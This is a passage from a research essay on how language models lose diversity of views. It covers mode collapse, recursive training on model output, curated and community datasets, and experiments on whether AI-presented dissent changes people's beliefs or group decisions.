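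They also found that no single model was best at producing varied answers. Choosing the best of 18 models for each request would have raised the score from 23.8 to 33.0 per cent, but a program trained to predict the best model reached only 26.3 per cent.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews research finding that the confidence models state in words is often too high and tends to land on multiples of 5, and that when models list several candidates, the figures often add up to more than 1. For estimating the spread of public opinion, however, stated figures came closer to the truth than the model's internal probabilities. A reader who sees "public debt: 0.08" in an answer about inflation will probably take it as an 8 per cent chance that the theory is right, when it is at best an estimate of how often a writer would give that answer.

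*String Seed of Thought*, a paper from the Japanese company Sakana AI, describes another prompt, which tells the model to write a random string of characters and work out its answer from the string instead of from its own preferences. When models are asked to flip a fair coin 100 times, their results are usually far from an even split, but this prompt brings some reasoning models close to true randomness. On NoveltyBench, which tests how varied a model's answers are, the method beat the alternatives in all six categories.

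For factual questions, it is better for a system to give everyone several explanations and use the random string only to vary which lesser-known ones are included. If it instead gives each person one randomly chosen explanation of inflation, for example, the population as a whole will know more theories, but many individuals will get a poor answer.

### Training that keeps the range

Prompting can't fully restore the variety lost in post-training. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that base models write more varied stories as they get larger, while their post-trained versions generally write less varied ones. Asking for several stories at once narrowed this gap without closing it.

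Their remedy separates the choice of what to write about from the skill of writing it:

1. During general training, they put short labels before each passage, giving its topic, setting, people and so on.
2. During post-training, the model learns to write good answers to fit given labels, but the training leaves its habits in choosing labels alone.
3. In use, the model first draws a set of labels and then writes an answer to match.

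The base model's stories scored 8.56. Ordinary training on example answers lowered the score to 6.88, while the new method kept it at 8.30, avoiding about 85 per cent of that drop with almost no change in accuracy on standard tests. The model was tiny by current standards, at 2.5 billion parameters. The method also works much less well if the labels are missing from general training, so a company can't simply add it to a finished model. Nobody has tried labels for schools of economic thought, though Springer and colleagues suggest that labels could describe different strategies for a mathematical proof.

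Other methods start from an existing model. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes putting some of the base model's layers back into the post-trained model. In three model families, this gave more varied answers to open-ended questions than the post-trained model did, with few extra mistakes. It also worked alongside verbalized sampling. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning that rewards variety only among answers that are good enough. Without that condition, a model can earn the reward by giving unusual but irrelevant answers.

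Ordinary training on examples can also restore variety if the examples are varied enough. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two of a model's answers to the same question match, and divided this by the rate for people. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the human population. On three large social surveys, three of the four models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and training on enough real responses brought all four close to 1. A model can also be too varied. On programming problems, where they measured similarity instead of exact matches, one starting ratio was as low as 0.74.

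This fits the evidence from Olmo 3, where examples from two teachers did the most damage. But matching a population gives each view only the share it already has, so answers that point out an error few people have noticed will still be rare.

Dierking and colleagues propose letting developers set the shares directly. A developer states how often each perspective should appear, and training then balances high ratings against closeness to that target. In their solution, the final share of each perspective is proportional to

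(share under ordinary training)^(1 − a) × (target share)^a

where a runs from 0, which ignores the target, to 1, which matches it exactly. If ordinary training would give two theories 95 and 5 per cent, the target is 70 and 30, and a is 0.5, the shares come out at about 87 and 13. Within each theory, the better answers keep the advantage that training gave them.

The practical version has had only a preliminary test, on one small Llama model. The method moved the mix of views closer to the target, while the model still learned to give answers its raters preferred on a separate question. The harder problem is deciding who chooses the target, since a bad choice would train false balance into the model that users would have no way to see.

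### Rarer isn't truer

All of these methods can help bring out views that a model learned in training but does not usually give, but they cannot supply information from a source missing from its training data. If the online-shop group publishes its figure after training ends, a model asked for ten estimates of last year's inflation might well include 5 per cent, but only as a guess. The number would be right, but it would not be evidence because it would not be based on any price data.

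The methods also don't distinguish neglected truths from uncommon mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on short factual questions, nearly all the extra answers were correct, but the questions covered facts that models have learned thoroughly, such as the names of American states. When Kirsten and colleagues kept asking models for more names, some gave many invalid ones. A model probably gives accurate answers until it runs out of facts it has learned, then starts making answers up, and nothing in the list marks where that happens. In the work on cutoffs, "valid" is also a weak standard, meaning only that a sentence reads properly and makes sense, so a false claim like "The main cause of inflation is sunspots" might pass.

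Ten answers from one model are not ten independent opinions, because they share the errors of the same training text. A system can still use the rarer answers as claims to look up. A long list of them would supply the rival claims needed to search for opposing evidence. The system could then show readers the claims that hold up, provided it had searched for evidence both for and against each one.

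## Can curated human data keep minority sources in training?

Better prompts can only bring out what a model has already learned, so a source missing from the training data has to be added. It also has to remain in the data as companies train new models on a web that contains more and more text from older models, because that text preserves common views better than rare ones.

### Why rare content goes first

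Model collapse is the degradation of models trained repeatedly on the output of models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, explained its main cause with a simple case. Imagine a model that does nothing but copy the frequencies in its training data. It writes M documents, the next model learns only from those, and so on. If each document has a probability q of containing a certain view, the chance that none of them contains it is

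(1 − q)^M

Suppose M is 1,000 and one document in 1,000 supports a particular theory of inflation. The chance that the theory disappears in the first round is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. A theory found in half the documents has almost no chance of disappearing. Once a view is lost, a model of this kind gives it a probability of zero and can't recover it, so the losses add up. After ten rounds, about 84 per cent of one-in-a-thousand views would have disappeared.

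Eventually only one view is left, but that takes far longer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that the expected number of rounds grows in proportion to the amount of data. It is on the order of a thousand rounds for 1,000 documents, and would be trillions for the amount of text companies use. A bigger sample also protects the theory in the example, which would have about 1,000 supporting documents in a collection of a million. The views in danger are those with only a handful of documents, however large the collection.

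Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop with a small language model and Wikipedia text. Later models produced more of the text that the first model was most likely to produce. They also produced some text that the first model would never have produced, because errors had built up. A count of distinct claims might therefore hold steady or rise while real sources disappear. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original text in every round, performance got only slightly worse.

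### Does keeping the human text prevent it?

The simple case assumes that each generation's output replaces everything before it. In practice, nobody deletes the old web when a new model comes out. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement with accumulation, in which each round's output joins the original data and all earlier output. For simple linear models, replacement adds the same amount of error every round, so the error after ten rounds is ten times that of the first. With accumulation, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, and the error is at most the first round's error multiplied by

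1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This comes to about 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65.

Other researchers are less optimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that even 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) argues that accumulating data can't make models better from one round of training to the next.

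Much of this dispute is about definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight meanings of "model collapse" in 28 papers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it for any lasting loss compared with training on clean data. A model that stays slightly worse forever has collapsed only by Dohmatob and colleagues' definition.

Both definitions concern average error, so they don't tell us whether a model retains minority sources. A model that forgets a theory found in one document in a million will predict ordinary text almost as well as before. Schaeffer and colleagues think the general alarm is overdone, but they still expect models to lose some rare content. They say that nobody knows how much or how quickly, and they found no work connecting accumulation to this kind of loss.

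Two results from 2026 suggest that keeping some human data may not be enough. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) studies networks of models that learn from each other. Suppose model A trains only on its own output, and model B trains on human text and A's output. A's errors keep growing, and B keeps training on them, so both collapse. A company that adds fresh human text every year can therefore still be harmed by another company's failure to do so. But the proof assumes that each round's data replace the previous round's, so it doesn't contradict the result about accumulation.

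The share of outputs labelled as a minority category can hide a decline in its most typical examples. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained an image generator on a mixture of real clothing pictures and the previous version's output, some of it with added noise. Bags were the rare category. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share. The noise had caused the classifier to label pictures of other things as bags and had made the actual bags less typical.

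These figures come from tiny training sets of images, so they are weak evidence about language models. But the same thing could happen with text. A religious minority might keep its share of the pages in a training set while those pages increasingly describe its beliefs in the majority's terms, and a developer who only counted pages would miss the change.

### One model or sixteen?

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether knowledge lasts longer when several models share it. The main experiment went as follows:

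1. Make 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and divide a fixed set of Wikipedia text among them at random, without overlap.
2. Train each copy on its share, then have it write the same amount of text.
3. Pool and shuffle everything the copies wrote, and deal it out equally as the next round's training data.
4. Repeat for ten rounds, each time measuring how well the models predict Wikipedia text that was not used in training.

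The single model did best at first because it had all the data. It stayed ahead on average for two or three rounds, depending on the model family, and then got worse quickly. Over the full ten rounds, the group of four models did best. The group of sixteen started badly, since each model had seen only a sixteenth of the text, but it improved as the rounds went on.

Hodel and West then replaced 10 per cent of the generated text with original Wikipedia text in every round. This helped the single model most and narrowed the gaps between the groups, but the best number of models hardly changed.

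Their explanation is that a model learns little from text much like its own, while a model trained on other material may still learn from that text. The amount of data also matters. When the pooled text is bad enough to do harm, a model trained on a sixteenth of it is harmed less than one trained on all of it. But Hodel and West's additional tests suggest that the amount of data can't explain the whole effect.

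The experiment shows that the number of models can matter even when the total amount of text is fixed, but it doesn't establish how many models the world needs. The main experiment used models with about 125 million parameters. When Hodel and West moved to about 350 million, the best number of models over ten rounds rose from four to sixteen. Because the answer changed this much between two very small model sizes, it can't be carried over to models thousands of times larger. The benefit of variety grew with size, which is encouraging, but two sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

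Companies also generally train a new model from scratch on an archive that includes a great deal of human text, whereas in this experiment at least 90 per cent of the text in each later round came from models. Hodel and West divided the text at random, so none of the models represented a community. They tested how well the models predicted ordinary Wikipedia prose, not whether they kept rare claims. In a side experiment closer to the real question, two models that each trained on a different collection did better from the start than one model trained on both. But each was tested only on its own collection, which made its task easier.

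Incentives are also a problem. A company that splits its data gets worse models now, while the benefit comes several generations later and goes to everyone. Hodel and West suggest subsidising specialised systems that use less common data or serve minority communities.

### More people, same majority

Collecting more fresh human text makes rare views less likely to disappear from the training data, but it may not make a model mention them more often. Doubling the sample in the first example from 1,000 to 2,000 documents cuts the chance of losing the theory in one round from 37 to about 14 per cent. If the new documents come from the same mixture, though, the theory still appears in only one document in 1,000. A model that copies those frequencies will mention it about as rarely as before, and post-training may make it rarer still because raters tend to favour typical answers.

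More ratings don't automatically help either. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, many of them contentious, such as abortion and religion. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer.

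Kirk and colleagues used the scores to simulate the choice of a single model for everyone. They drew a panel from the American participants, found the panel's favourite model, and worked out how well other people would have liked it. Larger panels were less likely to pick a poor model, so more human data helped in that respect. But compared with representative panels of the same size, panels of 100 white people seemed to choose models that the population as a whole liked better. Non-white people ended up worse off with those models, which a developer who tracked only average satisfaction would have missed.

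No model could have pleased everyone. Even the most popular one was people's first choice only about 45 per cent of the time when compared with three others chosen at random. Preferences also varied by region. For example, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall.

PRISM's own participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English. Its models are now several generations old, but averaging still gives larger groups more weight.

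### Four versions of the same answer

Even a perfectly representative panel can only choose among the answers it sees. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, the ratings won't show that anyone wanted a reply that draws on faith.

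To find out how common this is, the researchers asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India which answers they preferred to 60 everyday requests. The researchers had chosen the answers by hand to reflect contrasting values, such as traditional and secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the answers matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. On average, four answers drawn separately from the same model included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time.

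As a remedy, the researchers asked one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" instead of drawing four separate answers. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 per cent. This resembles asking a chatbot for a list of answers, but it happens before post-training, so it could also benefit users who would never think to ask for one.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then trained models on PRISM's questions to favour one set of values at a time. Training with ordinary candidate answers hardly changed the models' behaviour, even when the answers came from 21 different models. When the candidates were deliberately different, the retrained models beat the originals in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. An AI judge both chose the preferred answers and graded the results, so the experiment shows what such ratings could teach a model but is weaker evidence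 of what human raters would teach it.

The team used this method to build a larger collection called Community Alignment.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Typical comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| First set of answers | Drawn separately from different models | Three deliberately different, one default |

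Community Alignment records each person's choices, and at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. Developers can therefore see where people disagree and train for more than one group, but if they average the ratings, the minority's preferences will again count for little. The dataset is in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, so a Breton or Tamil speaker could take part only in a bigger language.

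Like better prompts, ratings also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, whoever the raters are.

### Separate models for separate communities

Another approach gives each community its own model. In *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024), six small models, trained on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media, each comment on a question. A larger model then writes an answer from their comments. Adding a community doesn't require retraining the large model, so the method can be used with a commercial model that outsiders can't modify.

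In the original tests, the system's answers covered more of the values relevant to a situation than the large models' own answers did. But on average, the final answer included only about 51 per cent of the community models' comments. Adding a model for Asian or African culture reduced the distance between the system's answers and surveys from countries on those continents, by 5.2 per cent for Asia and 6.7 per cent for Africa. The gains were small, perhaps because one model had to represent a whole continent.

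On health questions, the method did worse than telling the model to reflect diverse values. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 1,649 situations where people's values conflict, such as refusing a vaccination. ChatGPT's ordinary answers covered 26.7 per cent of the relevant values. The instruction raised this to 32.2 per cent, while consulting the community models lowered it to 18.1 per cent. The instruction did better than the community models for all eight post-trained models in the study. The community models were trained on political news, social media and descriptions of cultural norms, which may have taught them little about medicine.

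Both studies used models that are now old. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer approach that trains a single small model to give several perspectives itself, without the advisers.

Separate models might bring in knowledge that the large model lacks, and a community could correct or withdraw its own model. These are now the best arguments for separate models, rather than the need for a varied answer. To offer these benefits, the models would need sources of their own. Feng and colleagues built all their community models from the same Mistral model, so a mistake in Mistral's training could appear in every one of them and look like agreement between communities.

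### Who controls a community's text?

A community model needs text or recordings, and the people who collect this data have to decide who may use it. Mozilla's Common Voice, a project in which volunteers record themselves reading sentences, has published its recordings on terms that let anyone use them, including large companies. This has made speech technology possible in languages that companies had ignored.

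Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings from Māori speakers, built its own speech recognition system and declined to hand the data to outside companies. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and requires that uses of the data benefit Māori. Speakers may be more willing to contribute on such terms. But the licence covers only Te Hiku's own collection, so OpenAI did not need the broadcaster's permission to train its speech model Whisper partly on Māori audio from the internet.

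If a community keeps its archive closed, general-purpose chatbots will go on describing it from other people's accounts. But giving the archive away means losing any say in how companies use it, and the archive may have little effect anyway. If a company adds 10 million tokens of a community's oral history to a training set of 10 trillion, they make up one-millionth of the total. The model may learn very little from them unless the company repeats them or gives them extra weight.

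A licence could require that extra weight and give the archive's owners the right to test the finished model and have errors corrected. A small community has little bargaining power to win such terms from a large company, though several communities negotiating together might have more. The owners would keep more control if they let the company search the archive to answer questions but not train on it, because they could change or remove a document at any time.

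### When the supply dries up

Human text that was once freely available is becoming harder to collect. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that websites had sharply increased their restrictions on AI crawlers within a year, especially the most actively maintained sites in widely used training collections. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

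Site owners have good reasons to block crawlers, which cost them money and feed chatbots that may take their readers. But blocking probably reduces the variety of training data. A large newspaper can block crawlers and then sell its archive, much as Wikipedia sells faster access. A village newspaper that blocks them is unlikely to get an offer, so it disappears from new training data. Advertisers, campaign groups and others who want chatbots to repeat their message have a strong incentive to keep their sites open to crawlers.

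Some owners go further and feed crawlers nonsense, using programs such as Nepenthes, which traps them in a maze of generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found 36 of these pages in two of the web crawls behind FineWeb, a public training collection, but only one among more than 443 million documents in FineWeb itself. By contrast, one standard set of filters let through 93.6 per cent of the computer code from a tool called Poison Fountain, even though about two-thirds of the code the researchers audited had defects. Filters that judge how a text looks can admit well-formed errors and reject accurate text that is badly presented.

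Companies would also like to filter out text that models wrote, but it is hard to do so without losing human sources. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), about four-fifths of the growth in pages with AI-written or AI-edited text comes from sites on the edge of the web, which have few links to well-connected sites. A developer could avoid most of this text by keeping only well-connected sites, but that would also remove many human-written local and minority sites. Detectors are more selective, but they make mistakes, and the study had to correct for their error rates separately by language and other factors. Wrongly rejecting a human-written page does little harm in English, but it may remove the only account of something in a language with only a few thousand pages.

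Many other remedies don't suit text from the open web because, as *SynthSentry* (2026) notes, they assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model produced the text or has labels for it. Selecting new text by checking it against a trusted human collection can also backfire. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) proved that this speeds up the loss of diversity if the trusted collection is small and one-sided. Combining information from several organisations' collections reduced the problem and didn't require them to share the raw data.

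A developer can avoid the detection problem by relying on text from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and the large companies already have such archives. But an old archive can't contain last year's inflation figures, and for some languages it may include poor machine translations, which people were publishing long before chatbots.

Small-language Wikipedias are the clearest example. In a 2025 article for *MIT Technology Review*, Jacob Judah described how people who don't speak a language fill its Wikipedia with machine translations, often meaning to help. Wikipedia may be one of the largest online sources in that language, so developers train translation programs and chatbots on it. These models learn the mistakes in the translations, and volunteers then use the models to write more articles. When Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition, he deleted almost everything because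 hardly any of the articles came from people who spoke the language. He later asked for the edition to close, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed.

This is model collapse under conditions that the reassuring results don't cover. Accumulation limits the damage because the original human data stay in the collection, but a language with very little human text online has almost nothing to accumulate. Removing machine-written text isn't enough, either. In 2020, readers discovered that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written a large part of the Scots Wikipedia. An AI-text detector would have passed those articles, but a Scots speaker could have spotted the problem within minutes. For languages like these, developers would do better to pay speakers to check a small collection than to gather a larger one that nobody has read.

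## Do people change their minds when an AI shows them a dissenting view?

Better training data, retrieval and prompts can all expose readers to a dissenting view, but this corrects errors only if some of those readers change their minds or check the view.

A change of mind may not be a correction. Someone who reads the online-shop group's report and raises their estimate of inflation from 3 per cent to 5 has corrected an error only if 5 is right. If 3 is right, the report has introduced an error. Many experiments on this subject measure only whether beliefs changed, because they use questions with no agreed answer. Experiments that use questions with a known right answer are rarer and provide better evidence about error correction.

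### Searching for what you already believe

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, report 21 studies with a total of 9,906 participants. They argue that people's beliefs influence their search terms, that search engines return results closely matching those terms, and that the results then do little to change the beliefs.

To test the first step, they had 768 people rate their beliefs on six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and write a search term for each. Between 9 and 34 per cent of the terms leaned to one side, depending on the topic. The direction of the terms was weakly correlated with people's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when 713 other people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 per cent of this second group said they had worded their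 search to confirm what they believed, and leaving out that 8 per cent hardly changed the result. Most people probably don't mean to search narrowly.

For the second step, the researchers randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the phrase they had searched for, by between 0.29 standard deviations (crime rates) and 1.39 (nuclear energy). In a further test about caffeine, 251 people saw identical results under different search terms and their beliefs didn't differ, so the results rather than the wording had changed people's minds.

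Chatbot answers had a similar effect. In a study of 774 people, ChatGPT's replies to opposite queries about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy moved beliefs about half a standard deviation apart, even though they acknowledged the other side. A closing caveat evidently does much less to prevent this than an answer that covers both sides from the start.

### Should the user or the system broaden the search?

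Asking people to search again didn't help. In a study of 130 people, those who searched twice ended up with beliefs at least as closely tied to their original ones as those who searched once.

Another 431 people searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and the researchers asked them to consider how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs. The two groups' opinions were 0.87 points apart on a seven-point scale when the researchers asked this before the search, and 1.67 points apart when they asked it after people had given their opinions.

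Leung and Urminsky also tested changing the results people saw. In one study, 193 people looked up caffeine on a custom search engine. Half saw only results for their own search term, and their average belief about caffeine was 4.22. The other half saw those results alternated with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits", and their average was 4.72. In another study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental ability. One version gave the most relevant answer and the other gave a balanced answer with several perspectives, both in about 250 words. People who got the balanced answer were more positive about ageing (3.98 against 3.40) and found it just as useful and relevant.

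The researchers conclude that changing the system works better than prompting the user. Their evidence for this is limited, because they never tested the two side by side, and asking users a question before they searched did cut the gap roughly in half. A better argument for changing the system is that a user would need the reminder before every search, while a company can broaden everyone's results at once. Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing already broadened searches sometimes, for example by turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", but the narrow search effect still appeared when people used it to look up caffeine.

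Broader results also don't erase prior beliefs. In one study, 751 participants rated their beliefs about caffeine before and after searching. Half used their own search terms, and half used a balanced term. Prior beliefs still predicted later ones after the balanced search, only somewhat less strongly (a coefficient of 0.55, against 0.64 for participants who used their own terms).

None of these studies shows that beliefs became more accurate. People who grew more positive about ageing moved closer to the truth only if they had been too pessimistic before, and the researchers did not define a correct answer to compare beliefs against. They acknowledge that broader results could expose some users to more misinformation. Leung says in Biz New Orleans' *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias* that the team still needs to find out when this would happen. Broader results could also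 create false balance on a settled question.

### A chatbot that takes the other side

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research one of three divisive subjects: universal health care, student debt, or federal funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Participants used either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot built on GPT-4. For each topic, every system drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents.

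People asked the chatbot more one-sided questions than they asked the search engine. Among search users, the share of queries favouring their own side was only 1.5 percentage points higher than the share favouring the other side. Among chatbot users, the difference was 15 points, or 16 if the chatbot linked to its sources. People asked about three and a half questions each, so this is roughly one extra one-sided question for every two people. Using the chatbot didn't make their attitudes more extreme or their essays more one-sided. However, when they later read one article on each side, chatbot users showed a stronger preference than search users for the one they already agreed with.

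In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave some people a chatbot that leaned towards their existing view and gave others one that leaned against it. A positive number in the table means people favoured their original side.

| | Chatbot agrees | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sidedness of questions (percentage points) | 43 | 16 | 12 |
| One-sidedness of essays (percentage points) | 52 | 35 | 16 |
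| Shift towards original view (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The agreeing chatbot made people's questions far more one-sided. The disagreeing one barely changed their questions or attitudes compared with the neutral one. It seemed to make their essays more balanced, though the result was of borderline statistical significance. People can write down an opposing argument without believing it, so the essays show mainly that they had taken in what the chatbot told them. The opposing arguments could still help a community find an error if a reader checks them.

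The experiment had 223 participants, but the 75 who used the neutral chatbot came from the first experiment, so the comparison with them is not properly randomised. The chatbot is also now old.

Leung and Urminsky's later results are more encouraging, probably for two reasons. Their topics were less political, and Leung and Urminsky expect smaller effects where people hold strong views. Their broad chatbot also presented several perspectives, while Sharma and colleagues' chatbot argued against the user. People noticed that it was biased against them, which may have made them trust it less. An experiment would have to vary both the topic and the style of answer to show which matters more.

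### Dissenters who mean it

Before chatbots, psychologists asked whether a group benefits from an objection that nobody believes. Groups usually produce one by appointing a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the group's preferred choice. The alternative is authentic dissent, which comes from someone who really disagrees.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared sincere dissent with devil's advocacy by keeping the arguments the same. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) includes Nemeth's own account of the experiment. Each participant considered how much compensation someone should receive and read a fixed script presented as other people's arguments. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. In the dissent conditions, a third argued for a high amount. Nemeth told some participants that this was the person's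 true opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. Everyone then listed their thoughts about the case.

The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held, while authentic dissent led them to consider other possibilities. In a follow-up, Nemeth's team let some participants know what the devil's advocate really believed, but authentic dissent still did better on the quantity and quality of people's solutions. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that you can't argue with someone who is pretending. There is some purpose in making a good point to a real opponent, because they might change position.

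More varied thinking may not lead to a correct decision, so experiments with a right answer are needed too. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) had groups of three choose an airline pilot from four candidates, each with ten attributes. The best candidate, C, had seven good attributes and three bad, while the others had four good and six bad. But each member received only six attributes per candidate, chosen to mislead. Every member saw all four good attributes of each other candidate but only two of the bad ones. For C, they saw three good and three bad. The group could identify C as the best only by combining what its members knew.

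The researchers asked people privately for their first choice and used the answers to form the groups, so any disagreement was authentic.

| Preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose the right candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All prefer the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagree, and all are wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagree, and one is right | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone has all the information | 19 | 100% |

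The second row is the most interesting for outside perspectives, because the dissenter helped the group despite being wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes instead of 15 and mentioned 71 per cent of the available information instead of 54. While arguing about two bad candidates, their members brought up facts that pointed to a third.

The difference between 7 and 26 per cent only just reached statistical significance, and the assignment to groups was not fully random. The groups also started with every fact they needed. If all three members had relied on the same faulty reference, a longer discussion might not have revealed the fault. The first experiment of this kind, by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, found no benefit from disagreement, although its method of creating disagreement worked poorly.

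Assigned dissent may also help. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews in which devil's advocates improved group decisions, but note that the more structured discussion may explain the improvement.

### Is an AI only playing a role?

A chatbot told to object is much like an appointed devil's advocate. It will object whatever the evidence, and would defend the view it just attacked if told to, so its disagreement is not evidence that the group is wrong. Its arguments may still be good, but Nemeth's results suggest that people will give them less thought than the same arguments from someone who believes them.

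An experiment with 96 people supports this worry. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) split them into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and gave the junior reasons to prefer a different option than the seniors. In one version, an AI regularly posted its own counterarguments. In the other, the junior could also privately message the AI, which rephrased the message and posted it as its own. This was meant to let juniors dissent safely, because the seniors couldn't tell which objections came from a person.

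Using AI to relay juniors' dissenting views backfired. Juniors' average rating of psychological safety was 4.25 without AI and 3.17 when it relayed their views. They had hoped the AI would get their opinions noticed, but they watched seniors dismiss them. Their real dissent looked like role-play when it came from the AI. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

Juniors liked the version in which the AI only posted its own counterarguments. Their rating of the overall experience rose from 3.79 to 4.92, and some said that the discussion became more open. An AI dissenter might therefore help a human one, who no longer has to object alone. But the final decisions, which had no correct answer, hardly changed, and only 24 juniors took part.

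*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurately 120 groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with advice from a prediction program. The researchers had deliberately trained this program on biased data, so it did badly on Black defendants with few earlier offences. A chatbot based on GPT-3.5 then argued against either the program's advice or the majority of the group. It either joined in throughout the discussion or only asked questions at the start.

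Of the four versions, only the one that challenged the program's advice throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy. The gain was about 0.14 standard deviations, and it could be due to chance, since four versions were tested and the result was close to the significance threshold (p = 0.047). The chatbots that challenged the majority had no significant effect. No version significantly reduced the groups' reliance on the program when its advice was wrong, which is what a devil's advocate most needs to do.

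*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result so far. In the study, 138 groups of three worked on a hiring problem in which, as in the pilot task, members had to combine private information to find the best candidate. In some groups, GPT-5 followed the chat without seeing the candidates' ratings. It could summarise the discussion, encourage quiet members to speak, or suggest another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. With GPT-5, 56.5 per cent of groups succeeded, compared with 32.6 per cent without it. The success rate was the same whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

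This is a large improvement on a task with a right answer, but it is unknown how much of it came from the devil's advocacy, because every AI group could receive all three kinds of help. Members also started with information that favoured different candidates, so the AI was not making up for a lack of dissent in the group.

A group counted as successful only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore come from a third member joining two who were already right. Some evidence suggests that the AI also brought out new facts. Groups in which it wrote to everyone mentioned an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without AI. When it wrote to members privately, the average was 1.9, which was not significantly different from groups without AI.

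A system could report objections that real people hold instead of inventing its own. For example, it could tell a group that a named research team collected prices from online shops and got 5 per cent, and link to the data. The dissent would be authentic, and the group could check it. This approach also fits Mill's preference for hearing a case from someone who believes it. None of these three experiments tested it, but a version of Nemeth's design could. Researchers would show everyone the same argument, but tell some participants that it came from a chatbot, others that it came from an appointed devil's advocate, and others that it came from a real person who holds the view.

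### The Habermas Machine

Some AI systems try to resolve disagreement rather than provoke it. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It writes a statement that people with different opinions on a political question can endorse:

1. Each participant writes down an opinion.
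2. One language model drafts possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how strongly the participants would endorse each draft, and the system uses these predictions to choose.
4. Participants criticise the result, and the system revises it in response.

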